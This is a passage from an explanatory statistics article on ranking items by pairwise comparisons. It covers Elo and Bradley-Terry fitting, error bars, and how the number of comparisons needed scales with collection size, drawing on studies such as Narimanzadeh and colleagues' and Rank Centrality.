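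The usual remedy is to add a penalty that pulls extreme scores towards the average. Newman's version assumes, before seeing any data, that an item's chance of beating an average item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. This has the same effect as giving every item one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary average item. A comment that has won all five of its comparisons with average opponents then has a record of 6 to 1, which puts it 311 points above average. With ten wins out of ten, the record would be 11 to 1 and the lead 417 points.

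Kovuru and Jannu use a different, very weak penalty that grows with the square of each score. With the same five wins, the comment would land about 1,150 points above average. The judgements are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the penalty. Their design therefore withholds an agent's fitted score until the agent has taken part in 30 comparisons. A researcher with less data per item should state the penalty and not read much into the size of the highest and lowest scores.

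### Error bars

The bootstrap estimates how much the scores would change if the researcher collected the data again. A program draws comparisons at random from the original set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size, then fits the scores again. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of an item's scores is its confidence interval. Unlike shuffling, the bootstrap changes which comparisons are in the data.

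A faster method uses the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. If the peak is sharp, even a small change in the scores makes the recorded judgements much less probable, so the data determine the scores precisely. A comparison that A wins with probability p contributes p(1 − p) units of information about the gap between the two scores. That is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair but only 0.09 when the favourite wins 90% of the time. If judges compare the same two items n times, the standard error of the gap in logits is:

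1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

On the Elo scale, the 95% interval therefore extends at least 681/√n points in each direction, which is 68 points after 100 comparisons and 22 after 1,000. With more items, these contributions fill a table called the information matrix, which has one row and one column per item. Inverting the matrix, after fixing the zero point of the scale, gives the variance of every score. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the later software behind Chatbot Arena's leaderboards, uses such a formula instead of the bootstrap. This change and other improvements made the calculation more than 30 times faster.

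Kovuru and Jannu simulated how the intervals narrow as votes accumulate. They gave five agents known scores and drew pairs at random. The interval for the strongest agent extended 112 points either side of its score after 100 votes, 52 after 300 and 41 after 600. Since each vote involved two of the five agents, the strongest agent had been in roughly 40, 120 and 240 comparisons by then. Its true score lay inside the interval all 30 times they checked. The sequential score varied more than the fitted one on the same votes.

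By the same reasoning, a fixed K limits how precise sequential scores can become. Among many evenly matched items, the variance of a fitted score is roughly 4s²/n, where n is the number of comparisons per item. With K = 20, the standard deviation of sequential scores never falls below about 42 points. A batch fit reaches that level at about 70 comparisons per item and keeps improving with more.

Two items with overlapping intervals are not necessarily tied. In Kovuru and Jannu's example with 211 votes, the top agent's interval ran from 1073 to 1206 and the runner-up's from 988 to 1111. When the researchers repeatedly drew scores at random from the estimated uncertainty, the top agent came first 97% of the time.

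All these intervals are too narrow if the analyst treats repeated votes from one judge as independent, because those votes reflect the same person's tastes. Kovuru and Jannu correct for this by grouping the votes by judge, but the correction works only if there are more judges than scores to estimate. If three people had cast all 211 votes, Kovuru and Jannu would have published no interval. The sonar study, with six experts and 117 images, would also have too few judges for this correction. A study with many items and few judges can estimate how those judges rank the items much more reliably than how other people would.

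### Fixed collections and live streams

For a fixed set of texts or images, a batch fit with a mild penalty is the best choice. Computing power is no longer the obstacle it was when Elo calculated by hand. Averaging sequential scores over many shuffles of the judgements gives a similar ranking if K is large enough for the scores to settle, but takes more work.

Sequential updating suits items that change. Zanetti (2026), in *Matrix Concentration Inequalities for Time-Inhomogeneous Markov Chains*, proved that Elo scores can follow true scores as long as they drift slowly. The best K grows with the square root of the drift, so K should double if the items change four times as fast. Zanetti also showed that averaging the scores over a long period estimates an item's average level, which may be more useful for a tennis player whose form varies over a season. Each item still needs enough comparisons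 for its score to converge. Szczecinski examined six years of the FIFA men's football ranking, which uses a form of Elo, and found that the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not converged.

When the items are fixed but judgements keep arriving, a website can use both methods. In Kovuru and Jannu's design, a sequential update takes about 10 milliseconds and immediately shows judges the effect of their vote, while a batch fit runs every 30 seconds and supplies the official scores. If the site later discovers that a vote was invalid, it can leave that vote out of the next batch fit, but the sequential scores already include it.

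## What did the study that reported log-linear growth find?

In simulations, Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that comparing items in pairs usually gave more accurate labels than voting on them one at a time. They also found that the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew log-linearly with the number of items. A second test, using judgements from real people, was consistent with log-linear growth. It covered only 41 items, though, so it distinguishes log-linear growth from quadratic growth much better than from linear growth.

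### A simulated crowd

People usually label large collections by majority vote, with several people labelling each item and the most common label winning. Testing whether comparisons do better requires knowing the right answers, but nobody knows the true toxicity of a real comment, so Narimanzadeh and colleagues simulated 512 items and 100 judges.

The study's model represents each item as a long list of observable features, such as the number of swear words. Each judge gives every feature a weight, and the weighted sum is how strongly that judge perceives the quality in question. The item's true score is the average of these sums across the whole population. The US Supreme Court's 1957 obscenity test similarly relied on an imagined "average person".

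The simulated judges can disagree for three reasons:

- They weight the features differently, so they perceive the same item differently. The researchers call the spread of these perceptions ambiguity in perception.
- They have different personal thresholds for calling an item toxic. This affects votes but not comparisons.
- They cannot always tell two items apart, and then call them equal. This is ambiguity in comparison, and it affects only comparisons.

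The researchers turned the Elo scores into two labels, positive and negative, so that they could measure both methods in the same way. Their measure was the f1 score, which combines precision, the share of items labelled toxic that really are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic items that the method finds:

f1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 comments are toxic and a method labels 90 comments as toxic, 76 of them correctly. Its precision is 84%, its recall is 76% and its f1 score is 0.80. If half the items are positive and the method also labels half as positive, f1 equals the share of correct labels, and guessing gives 0.5.

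### Comparisons against votes

Majority voting used three votes per item, or 1,536 in all. The number of comparisons ranged up to 12 times that.

Comparisons had the clearest advantage when the judges had different thresholds, and the advantage grew as the thresholds varied more. When the judges differed only in how they perceived the items, the two methods performed equally well with the same number of tasks. Comparisons outperformed the other method as their number rose beyond 1,536, especially if perceptions varied a lot.

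A rough calculation explains both results. A vote gives information about one item, and its noise comes from one perception plus the judge's threshold. A comparison has twice the perceptual noise because it involves two perceptions, but it gives information about two items. The two methods therefore perform about equally well when all the judges share one threshold. Differences between thresholds add noise only to the votes.

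The lead at higher numbers is less impressive than the tie, because the number of comparisons grows while the number of votes stays fixed. The researchers argue that majority voting scales poorly beyond three votes per item, but they also tested 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 votes. With moderately varied thresholds, comparisons still gave a higher f1 score for the same number of tasks, though by a slightly smaller margin. Majority voting is also a fairly weak baseline, since it treats a 2–1 vote the same as a 3–0 vote.

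Ambiguity in comparisons generally favoured voting, as expected, but a moderate amount made the comparison method more accurate. The researchers attribute this to ties, which pull the scores of similar items towards each other. The benefit peaked at an ambiguity of 0.8. At an ambiguity of 2, a judge could not distinguish an item at the 3rd percentile from one at the 97th, and most of the information was lost.

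Real judges may use ties less helpfully. Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, asked online workers which of two web pages was more relevant to a search. When the workers could call the pages equivalent, they did so 39% of the time. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 without the tie option and 0.25 with it. Part of that drop may come from having three options instead of two.

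### Bias and random answers

The researchers then gave half the items an extra feature that should have been irrelevant to the answer, like the race of the person in a profile photo. Most judges held the feature against the item, giving it an average weight of about −0.78 on a scale from −1 to 1. Both methods produced biased labels, but the bias was generally much smaller with comparisons. The researchers conclude that majority voting increases the bias.

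The size of that advantage depends on how one measures bias. Narimanzadeh and colleagues measured it as the average difference between predicted and true labels among the items with the feature. Comparisons are relative, so pushing half the items down pushes the other half up. If the cut-off between labels is the median score, the affected items fall only half as far below it as they would below a fixed threshold, and the unaffected items rise above it by the same amount. The gap between the two groups would be just as wide, but the measure would miss half of it because it covers only the affected items.

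In another test, up to 90% of the judges answered at random. Again the two methods performed equally well when judges did the same number of tasks, and the comparison method improved as judges made more comparisons. More comparisons can make up for random answers because these favour neither item, but they cannot remove a prejudice that most judges share.

### Testing the growth by data collapse

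The researchers simulated collections of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 items to find out how the required number of comparisons grows with collection size. For each size N, they plotted the f1 score against the number of comparisons, m. Every curve rises and then flattens, but larger collections need more comparisons to reach the same f1 score.

The researchers then divided the number of comparisons, m, by N log N and plotted the curves again. All five simulated curves fell on a single line, as they should if the required number of comparisons grows in proportion to N log N. This is called data collapse. For example, if a certain accuracy takes 2N ln N comparisons, the smallest collection needs about 31,000 and the largest about 681,000, but dividing by N ln N gives 2 for both.

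Hui and Berberich describe earlier work on search results that had already reduced the number of comparisons from quadratic to log-linear. It assumed that judges are consistent, so nobody needs to compare A with C once A has beaten B and B has beaten C. That approach chooses each pair based on earlier answers, whereas Narimanzadeh and colleagues' result concerns random pairs, which a researcher can draw up before judging starts.

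### The test on real conversations

For the test on real data, Narimanzadeh and colleagues collected judgements on 41 Twitter conversations. Two judges compared each of the 820 possible pairs, which gave 1,640 judgements.

Real conversations have no known true scores, so the researchers used the Elo scores from all 1,640 judgements as the benchmark. They created smaller subsets by picking 25, 30, 35 or 40 conversations at random and discarding every judgement that involved the others. A conversation counted as positive if its benchmark score was above the median of its subset. The researchers then drew random samples of the remaining judgements, calculated Elo scores from each sample and checked how well these reproduced the labels. After many repetitions, they plotted the average F1 score for each subset size. These curves also fell onto a single curve when the researchers divided m by N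 log N.

The benchmark was reasonably precise. Each conversation was compared 80 times, so a batch fit would have a standard error of about 39 Elo points if the conversations were evenly matched. But the samples came from the same judgements as the benchmark, which makes them look more accurate than they are. As a sample grows towards the full set of judgements, its f1 score approaches 1 even if the benchmark ratings are inaccurate.

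By a rough calculation, if all the judges had tossed coins, a random sample of 350 judgements would still put about 65% of the conversations on the same side of the median as the full set of 1,640, because the sample makes up about a fifth of that set. Guessing each conversation's side would get 50%. Reaching a given accuracy against the conversations' true scores therefore probably takes more comparisons than the real-data curves suggest.

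### Scaling up from a pilot

The researchers turned their result into a procedure for planning a study:

1. Take a small sample of the items and have judges compare every pair.
2. Calculate benchmark scores from all the judgements.
3. Draw random samples of the judgements, and find how many it takes to reach the desired f1 score.
4. Scale that number up in proportion to N log N for the full collection.

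The researchers project from their own data that 1,000 conversations would need about 16,000 comparisons for an f1 score of 0.8. Each conversation would appear in about 32 comparisons, and the total is about 3% of all 499,500 pairs, or roughly 2.3 times N ln N. The median comparison in their experiment took 44.5 seconds, so the work would take about 198 hours, while judging every pair once would take nearly 6,200 hours. The pilot's 1,640 judgements add about 20 hours.

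An f1 score of 0.8 is a modest target. With a cut-off at the median, it means about 200 of the 1,000 conversations would get the wrong label. Most of those would lie near the median, where a mistake matters least for many purposes. The f1 score also does not depend on the size of the gaps between Elo scores, so it suits scores that have not yet fully spread out.

The projection implies that 41 conversations need about 350 comparisons to reach the same f1 score. Starting from that number, other growth rates lead to very different totals for 1,000 items:

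| Growth from 41 to 1,000 items | Comparisons | Comparisons per item | Hours at 44.5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 8,600 | 17 | 106 |
| Log-linear | 16,000 | 32 | 198 |
| Quadratic (a fixed share of all pairs) | 215,000 | 430 | 2,660 |

A researcher who follows the log-linear rule will collect almost twice as many comparisons as necessary if the true growth is linear, but the extra comparisons make the scores more accurate. If the growth is quadratic, the researcher will collect less than a thirteenth of the comparisons needed. The most important question for planning is therefore whether the evidence rules out quadratic growth.

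### How well the data separate the growth rates

Narimanzadeh and colleagues say that they offer no mathematical proof of log-linear growth and that one would be a valuable addition. Their evidence is the collapse of the curves, which they plot only for N log N and not for the alternatives.

If growth were linear, dividing by N log N would overcorrect and put the curves for large collections too far to the left, while if it were quadratic, they would remain too far to the right. For each case, the table shows how far apart the curves for the smallest and largest collections would be, as a ratio of their horizontal positions at the same f1 score.

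| | Simulation | Real judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Range of N | 2,048 to 32,768 | 25 to 40 |
| Growth in N | 16-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Growth in log N | 1.36-fold | 1.15-fold |
| Mismatch if growth is linear | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| Mismatch if growth is quadratic | 11.7 | 1.40 |

The simulation rules out quadratic growth, because curves that differ by a factor of nearly 12 could not appear to coincide. Linear growth would produce a mismatch of 36%, which is harder to spot but should still be visible if the curves are precise. The simulation is therefore some evidence against linear growth, at least for this model of judges and this version of the Elo system. This is slightly surprising, because f1 is an average over all the items, and a constant number of comparisons per item might be enough for averages of that kind.

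With the real judgements, even quadratic growth would separate the curves by only 40%, and linear growth by 15%. Differences that small barely change the f1 score. Near an f1 of 0.8, 15% more comparisons would raise f1 by only about 0.01, and 40% more by about 0.025, assuming that each estimated score is the true score plus bell-curve noise whose variance halves when the number of comparisons doubles.

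Averaging over many random samples makes the curves smooth enough to show such differences, but the smoothness is partly misleading because all the subsets come from the same 41 conversations. A subset of 40 leaves out just one of them. The error bands show how much the average would change with more resampling, not how much the curves would differ for 41 other conversations or another group of judges. The real data are therefore moderate evidence against quadratic growth and almost no evidence on whether log-linear growth is better than linear.

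A pilot would need a wider range of sizes to distinguish linear from log-linear growth. Going from 25 items to 400 would raise log N by 86%, enough for the two to predict clearly different results. But comparing every pair of 400 items takes 79,800 judgements. The pilot could use fewer judgements by taking the benchmark from a large random sample of pairs. Keeping those judgements separate from the ones under test would also remove the overlap with the benchmark.

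### Similar checks in later studies

Several later studies have measured how well the scores can be recovered by comparing only a fraction of all pairs. They kept the number of items fixed, so their results are relevant to the projected 16,000 comparisons but not to the growth rate.

The closest in size is Haak and Schaer's simulation of 1,000 texts with different degrees of bias. Each text was compared once per round, so the simulated judges made 12,000 comparisons in 24 rounds. The estimated order then had a rank correlation of about 0.92 with the true order, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. For scores that follow a bell curve, that corresponds to placing about 88% of the items on the correct side of the median. The simulation thus exceeded the projection's 80% with three-quarters as many comparisons.

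The two results are compatible, because the multiplier in front of N log N depends on how noisy the judges are. Haak and Schaer's judges picked the right text 80% of the time when the two were 90 points apart on a scale of 1,000, and almost always when the gap was large. The people who compared Twitter conversations may have found the task harder. The scoring method matters too. In all of Haak and Schaer's set-ups, a Bradley-Terry fit was more accurate than sequential Elo on the same comparisons.

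Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, also found that a Bradley-Terry fit recovered the true values better than Elo did, using 100 simulated items and about 550 random comparisons, or 11 per item. Comparing all 4,950 pairs gave a correlation of about 0.96 with the true values. Narimanzadeh and colleagues used sequential Elo, so a batch fit to the same judgements might reach an f1 score of 0.8 with fewer than 16,000 comparisons.

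Haak and Schaer also ran 24 rounds of comparisons on 3,673 real sentences from news articles, with a small AI model as the judge. Experts had already labelled each sentence as biased or unbiased. Elo ratings and a Bradley-Terry fit each achieved an F1 score of 0.79 against these labels, averaged over the two labels. A larger model that labelled each sentence directly also scored 0.79. If a project only needs two labels, comparisons may add little, and their main benefit is a finer scale.

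*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) used a check much like the first three steps of the pilot procedure. An AI model judged all 1,225 pairs in each set of 50 paintings, and the researchers calculated Elo scores from random samples of those judgements. With 612 pairs, the rank correlation with the full-set scores averaged 0.986, and the researchers chose that number per set as the budget for their human experts. As with the Twitter conversations, the sample was part of the data it was compared against, in this case about half. Human experts may also be less consistent than the AI model.

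*Uncertainty-driven Sampling for Efficient Pairwise Comparison Subjective Assessment* (2024) reports weaker results for random halves of the trials in two image-quality datasets, where the resulting scores correlated only 0.83 and 0.66 with the reference scores. These are ordinary correlations, which a few extreme scores can distort, while rank correlations depend only on the order. Even so, the contrast with 0.986 is a reason to run a pilot on the actual items and judges instead of relying on a percentage from another study.

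### How long a comparison takes

The total time needed depends on both the number of comparisons and how long each one takes. People often find comparing two items easier than rating one, but they have to look at both. Whether a comparison is faster than a rating therefore depends on how long the items take to read.

Hui and Berberich timed reading and judging separately. Once workers had read the web pages, they needed 1.8 seconds to pick the more relevant of two and 2.6 seconds to grade a single one. Including the reading, a comparison took 34.2 seconds and a grade took 24.2 seconds. Earlier research with trained judges had found the opposite, that comparisons took 40% less time than grades.

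For short captions, the two effects roughly cancelled out. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took an average of 10.2 seconds to rate how well a caption fitted its image, and about 9.5 seconds to compare two. Comparing was much faster for paintings, which need no reading. Participants in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) spent 27.3 seconds on a rating and 10.7 on a comparison, but the analysis used only five people's answers, and they agreed with each other less when comparing. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of videos of computer-generated gestures, people finished each page about 6 seconds sooner when comparing.

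People who compared finished sooner in all seven experiments by Shah and colleagues, which seems to favour comparisons more strongly, but they may also have given fewer answers. Both groups saw the same questions, but the comparing group saw them in pairs, so it gave half as many answers if each question appeared in only one pair. In that case, based on the times in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later version of the study, one comparison took between 0.9 and 1.5 times as long as one rating. The later version also reports a smaller gap between the groups for the distances between cities. In it, people who gave numbers took 144 seconds and got the order wrong 20% of the time, compared with 305 seconds and 46% in the earlier version.

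Online comments and conversations are closer to web pages than to paintings, so a comparison probably takes at least as long as a vote. Three votes on each of 1,000 conversations would be 3,000 tasks, against the projected 16,000 comparisons, so comparing would take more than five times as long even if each task took the same time. For paintings, 16,000 comparisons at 10.7 seconds each would take about 48 hours, while rating each of 1,000 paintings five times would take 38 hours.

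## Why can far fewer than all pairs be enough?

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only one score per item. A collection of 1,000 comments has 499,500 pairs, yet the model can calculate the chance of every result from 1,000 scores. Since the zero point is arbitrary, the judges' answers only have to determine 999 differences between scores. Each answer also gives information about other comments linked to the pair in the comparison graph.

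On that reasoning, the number of comparisons would only need to grow linearly with the number of items. It gains a logarithmic factor if the researcher also wants randomly drawn pairs to reach every item, the scores to put all the items in the right order, or even the least accurate score to be close to the truth.

### How indirect comparisons add up

*Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) treats the comparison graph as an electrical network. Each link is a resistor whose resistance is the variance of the gap its comparisons measure. Resistances add up along a chain, as uncertainty does, and parallel routes lower the resistance because each supplies separate evidence. The network's resistance between two items is then the variance of their estimated gap. Chen shows that a maximum-likelihood fit with enough data comes close to this variance,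 which is about the best any method can do.

Suppose all the items are evenly matched and judges compare A with B ten times. The estimated gap between their ratings has a variance of 4/10 = 0.4 in squared logits, which gives a standard error of 110 Elo points. If judges instead compare A and B ten times each with a third item, C, the variance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and the standard error is 155 points. If they also compare A and B ten times each with a fourth item, D, the two indirect routes together halve the variance to 0.4, the same as ten direct comparisons.

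In a large collection, nearly all the information about the gap between two comments comes from comparing each of them with other comments. Suppose judges compared every pair of 1,000 evenly matched comments once. The direct comparison of A and B would contribute 0.25 units of information about their gap, and each of the 998 indirect routes through one other comment would contribute 0.125 units. The total would be about 125 units, of which the direct comparison would supply 0.2%.

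How many pairs a researcher can leave out depends on how often judges see each item. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) proves that in a well-connected network with at most one comparison per pair, the resistance between A and B is close to 1/c(A) + 1/c(B), where c is the number of comparisons an item took part in. This formula gives each comparison a resistance of 1, but a comparison between evenly matched items has a resistance of 4. With 20 such comparisons per item, the variance of the estimated difference between A and B is about 4 × (1/20 + 1/20) = 0.4, which again gives a standard error of about 110 points. In a random network where every item has exactly 20 links, the paper's bound puts the variance at most about 9% higher.

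This formula does not include the number of items, so twenty comparisons per item give roughly the same precision for 1,000 comments as for a million, even though they cover 2% of the pairs in the first case and 0.002% in the second.

All the indirect evidence depends on the Bradley-Terry model being right. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites research on about 200 chess programs whose results the model did not fit well. In such cases, the results of the missing pairs could differ from the model's predictions, and the standard errors would not reflect this.

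### Reaching every item

A random pair includes any given item with probability 2/N. The chance that m random pairs all miss it is about exp(−2m/N), so the expected number of items that nobody has judged is:

unseen items ≈ N × exp(−2m/N)

If pairs are chosen at random from N items, the expected number of items that judges have not yet seen falls to about one after m = (N/2) ln N comparisons. The logarithm arises because the last few items take a long time to turn up, since most new pairs by then consist of items that judges have already seen.

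| Random comparisons among 1,000 items | Comparisons per item | Expected unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 135 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 18 |
| 3,450 | 6.9 | 1 |
| 5,750 | 11.5 | 0.01 |

Items that nobody has judged are usually the last obstacle to a connected graph. For 1,000 items, the graph is connected about 37% of the time with 3,450 comparisons and 99% of the time with about 5,750. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives the same limit as a probability for each pair. The graph may be disconnected if the chance of comparing any given pair is below about ln N / N, which is 0.69% for 1,000 items.

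It may not matter much if comparisons don't link a few comments to the rest. After 2,000 random comparisons of 1,000 comments, about 980 are already in one connected group, which the researcher can score as usual. The others need a few extra comparisons.

N − 1 well-chosen comparisons are enough to connect N items. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that draws a random tree, a network with no loops that connects all the items, and has a judge compare only the pairs it links. For 1,000 items, that takes 999 comparisons. A tree can never satisfy Ford's condition, so the method adds a penalty on extreme scores and repeats the procedure with new trees. A simpler plan is to pair off all the items at random in each of several rounds. Three rounds, or 1,500 comparisons, almost always connect 1,000 items.

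Even with planned rounds, the number of comparisons per item must still grow with the logarithm of the number of items if the analyst wants a maximum-likelihood fit without a penalty, because every item needs at least one win and one loss. If the items are evenly matched and each has c comparisons, about 2N / 2^c of the N items will have won or lost every time. With ten comparisons each, that is about 2 items out of 1,000 but nearly 2,000 out of a million. Reducing this to about one item takes 11 comparisons per item for 1,000 items and 21 for a million. A mild penalty gives these items finite scores and makes the extra comparisons unnecessary.

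### The information in a complete order

N items can be ordered in N! ways (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N), so identifying one order takes log₂(N!) bits of information, or about 8,530 bits for 1,000 items. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* notes that an answer with two possible values carries at most one bit. No method can therefore reliably find an arbitrary order of 1,000 items from fewer than about 8,530 comparisons, no matter how it chooses the pairs or how accurate the judges are.

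This minimum, log₂(N!), is approximately N log₂ N − 1.44N, so it grows log-linearly. Each item appears in an average of about 17 comparisons when there are 1,000 items, and about 37 when there are a million.

Judges' errors raise the minimum. If a judge picks the right item 90% of the time, each answer gives at most 0.53 bits of information about which item is higher. At 75%, it gives at most 0.19 bits. If judges had the same accuracy on every pair, the minimum for 1,000 items would be about 16,000 comparisons at 90% accuracy and 45,000 at 75%.

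This information argument applies only to a complete ranking, which many studies don't need. Dividing 1,000 items into a top half and a bottom half takes about 995 bits, slightly less than one per item, and that ratio hardly changes as the collection grows. Narimanzadeh and colleagues measured accuracy on this kind of division, so the argument cannot explain their log-linear result.

### The largest of many errors

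Even if every score is equally precise, a larger collection has more chances of containing a large error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest of N errors is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations. This formula gives 3.7 for 1,000 items and 5.3 for a million, slightly more than the true average size of the largest error.

With c comparisons per item, an evenly matched item's score has a standard error of about 2/√c logits. To keep the largest error within e logits, the researcher therefore needs:

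c ≈ 8 ln N / e²

Getting every score within 100 Elo points (0.58 logits) of the truth takes about 167 comparisons per item for 1,000 items and about 333 per item for a million. If only a standard error of 27 points is needed, about 167 comparisons per item are enough for a collection of any size.

The rough calculation treats the errors as independent and exactly bell-shaped, but rigorous proofs give the same growth. For random pairs, *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* gives a largest error of order √(ln N / c). Han and colleagues extend this to designs where some pairs are much more likely to be compared than others. Their result still requires a minimum probability for the least likely pair. If every pair had only that probability, the average number of comparisons per item would have to grow faster than (ln N)².

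### What Rank Centrality proved

Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, proved that slightly more than N log N random comparisons are enough to recover the scores of N items if the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their method uses a random walk between items on the comparison graph. At each step, the walker picks each of the current item's opponents with probability 1/d, where d is the largest number of opponents any item has, so at an item with fewer opponents it sometimes picks none. It moves to the chosen opponent with a probability equal to the share of the two items' comparisons that the opponent won, and otherwise stays put. The walker spends more time at better items, and the share of time it spends at each item is that item's estimated worth.

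To see why this works, suppose that A has a worth of 3 and B a worth of 1. A walker at A who picks B moves there 25% of the time, while a walker at B who picks A moves 75% of the time. In the long run, the walker must make as many moves from A to B as from B to A. The picking probability of 1/d is the same in both directions and cancels out, which leaves:

time at A × 0.25 = time at B × 0.75

The walker therefore spends three times as long at A, which matches the ratio of the worths. The same balance holds for every linked pair, so the walk combines direct and indirect evidence without a separate calculation for each route.

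The main theorem for random pairs bounds the total error in the worths, relative to their overall size. The bound is proportional to √(ln N / c), so the error stays below a fixed level if the number of comparisons is a large enough multiple of N log N. The error shrinks towards zero if the number of comparisons grows even slightly faster than N log N.

Negahban and colleagues also point out that order N log N random comparisons are necessary, because with fewer the graph may be disconnected. This coverage argument applies to any scoring method, but only when every item must have a score and the pairs are chosen at random rather than by a planned schedule.

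The proof establishes a growth rate, but its constants are far too large for planning a study. For 1,000 items and 99% certainty, it assumes that each item has about 4,400 different opponents, when only 999 exist. The required number of repetitions also grows with the fifth power of the ratio between the highest and lowest worths.

In simulations with 400 items whose worths varied tenfold, Rank Centrality was about as accurate as a maximum-likelihood fit. Ranking items by their share of wins left an error that did not disappear when judges compared the same pairs more often, because a share of wins ignores who the opponents were. An item that happened to meet weak opponents is ranked too high.

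Researchers have found similar rates for other methods. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) lists bounds of N log N, sometimes with extra powers of the logarithm, for several maximum-likelihood and sorting methods. Most such results show how many comparisons are enough, not how many are necessary, so a logarithm in them may come from the method of proof rather than a real need for more data.

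### Why the shape of the network matters

Two networks with the same number of comparisons can give ratings of very different precision. Suppose a researcher has about 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 evenly matched items. The researcher could arrange the items in a chain and have judges compare each neighbouring pair ten times, or use a random network in which each item is compared once with each of 20 others.

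| | Chain | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per item | 20 | 20 |
| Standard error of the gap between neighbours in the chain | 110 points | about 110 points |
| Standard error of the gap between the two ends of the chain | about 3,500 points | about 110 points |

The chain works as well as the random network for comparing neighbours, but the only route between its ends has 999 links, and the uncertainty of each link adds to the total. In the random network, many routes of only a few steps each connect any two items.

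The spectral gap measures this difference with a single number. The gap is large if a walker who follows the links at random, ignoring who won, soon reaches a position that has nothing to do with the starting point. This takes about ten steps in the random network, but in the chain a walker needs about a million steps on average just to get from one end to the other, so the gap is tiny. A small gap means that some groups of items are only weakly linked to the rest, so the position of each such group on the common scale is uncertain. For a general network, the number of comparisons in Negahban and colleagues' theorem grows with the inverse square of the spectral gap.

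*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* uses a version of the gap to work out how the error depends on the shape of the network. Its bounds imply the following growth rates for a fixed mean squared error, assuming that the range of true scores stays the same:

| Network | Growth in total comparisons |
|---|---|
| Random network with a fixed number of links per item | N |
| Star (every item compared with one reference item) | N |
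| Square grid | between N and N² |
| Chain or ring | between N² and N³ |
| Two halves, each with all its pairs compared, and one link between them | between N² and N³ |

In a star design, judges compare every other item with a single reference item. The number of comparisons needed grows as slowly as possible with the number of items, but the design is less efficient than a random network. With the same 10,000 comparisons, the estimated gap between two ordinary items would have a variance of 0.8 in the star and 0.4 in the random network. Judges would also have to look at the reference item 10,000 times.

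Adding a few comparisons between items farther apart can greatly improve a chain of comparisons. Chen studied items arranged in a line, where judges can only compare those within a certain distance of each other. Once that distance is around the square root of N (about 32 places for 1,000 items), distant items are nearly as easy to compare using the results as close ones. This could help a researcher whose judges can only compare similar items, such as essays on related topics.

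When only a few pairs of players link two groups, the researcher can compare those pairs more often. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti simulated two leagues of 20 players joined by a single link. Their theory predicts that the number of games needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of players if every link is equally likely to be chosen, but almost linearly with the best choice of probabilities. In the simulation, the scores converged much faster when the joining link was chosen more often. On a sparse random network, though, the optimised schedule did slightly worse than equal probabilities. The spectral gap, a measure of how well connected the network is, describes the hardest possible set of true scores, and scores unrelated to the network's shape are easier to estimate.

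Comparisons need not be spread evenly across pairs. Some earlier guarantees became weaker when a few pairs received far more comparisons than others, which suggested that extra data could do harm. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (Yang and Ma, 2026) proves a bound on the largest error for any connected network with a large enough spectral gap. Additional comparisons never weaken this bound, even if an opponent who has seen the first answers chooses the extra pairs to mislead the analyst. In exchange, the bound includes an additional factor of ln N.

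### A guarantee for the Elo system

All these results concern methods that use the judgements together. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti proved one for sequential Elo scores. If M is the largest distance of any true score from the average, in logits, and λ is the spectral gap for the chosen pairing probabilities, their bound has this form:

mean squared error ≤ constant × e^(4M) × (ln N)² / (λ² × N × m)

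When all pairs are equally likely, λ is 2/(N − 1). The formula then gives an error proportional to N (ln N)² / m, so a fixed error requires on the order of N (ln N)² comparisons. Going from 1,000 items to 10,000 multiplies the comparisons needed by 17.8, compared with 13.3 for log-linear growth and 10 for linear growth.

The theorem requires answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model and scores averaged over many updates. It also requires a K-factor that suits the number of comparisons and a cap of M on every score. Few real Elo systems have such a cap, but it may mainly serve to make the proof easier. In simulations without a cap, with 100 to 1,000 players whose true scores lay between −1 and 1, no Elo score went beyond 1.75 in 50,000 games.

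The range of scores affects the bound much more than the logarithms do. The factor e^(4M) is 55 if no item is more than 174 Elo points from the average, and about 3,000 if the limit is 347 points. Part of this factor reflects a real difficulty, because comparisons with a predictable winner reveal little. But even a comparison between the two extremes of the wider range carries about 1/14 as much information as an even match, so most of the factor probably comes from the proof method rather than the problem itself.

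The squared logarithm isn't essential either. Zanetti later bounded the expected error of the current scores, without averaging them over time. That bound shows that order N comparisons are enough for a given mean squared error if the true scores are fixed and all pairs are equally likely to be chosen. It still requires the cap, and it limits the average error over repeated experiments, whereas the earlier theorem limits the error in nearly every experiment.

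Zanetti's bound doesn't help in choosing K, just as the earlier theorem doesn't help in choosing the number of comparisons. If all true scores are within about 174 points of the average, the bound requires a K of about 0.1 to guarantee a typical error of 87 points, whereas Szczecinski's approximation for the fluctuations suggests that a K of about 87 would be small enough.

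## Does the growth depend on what the scores must achieve?

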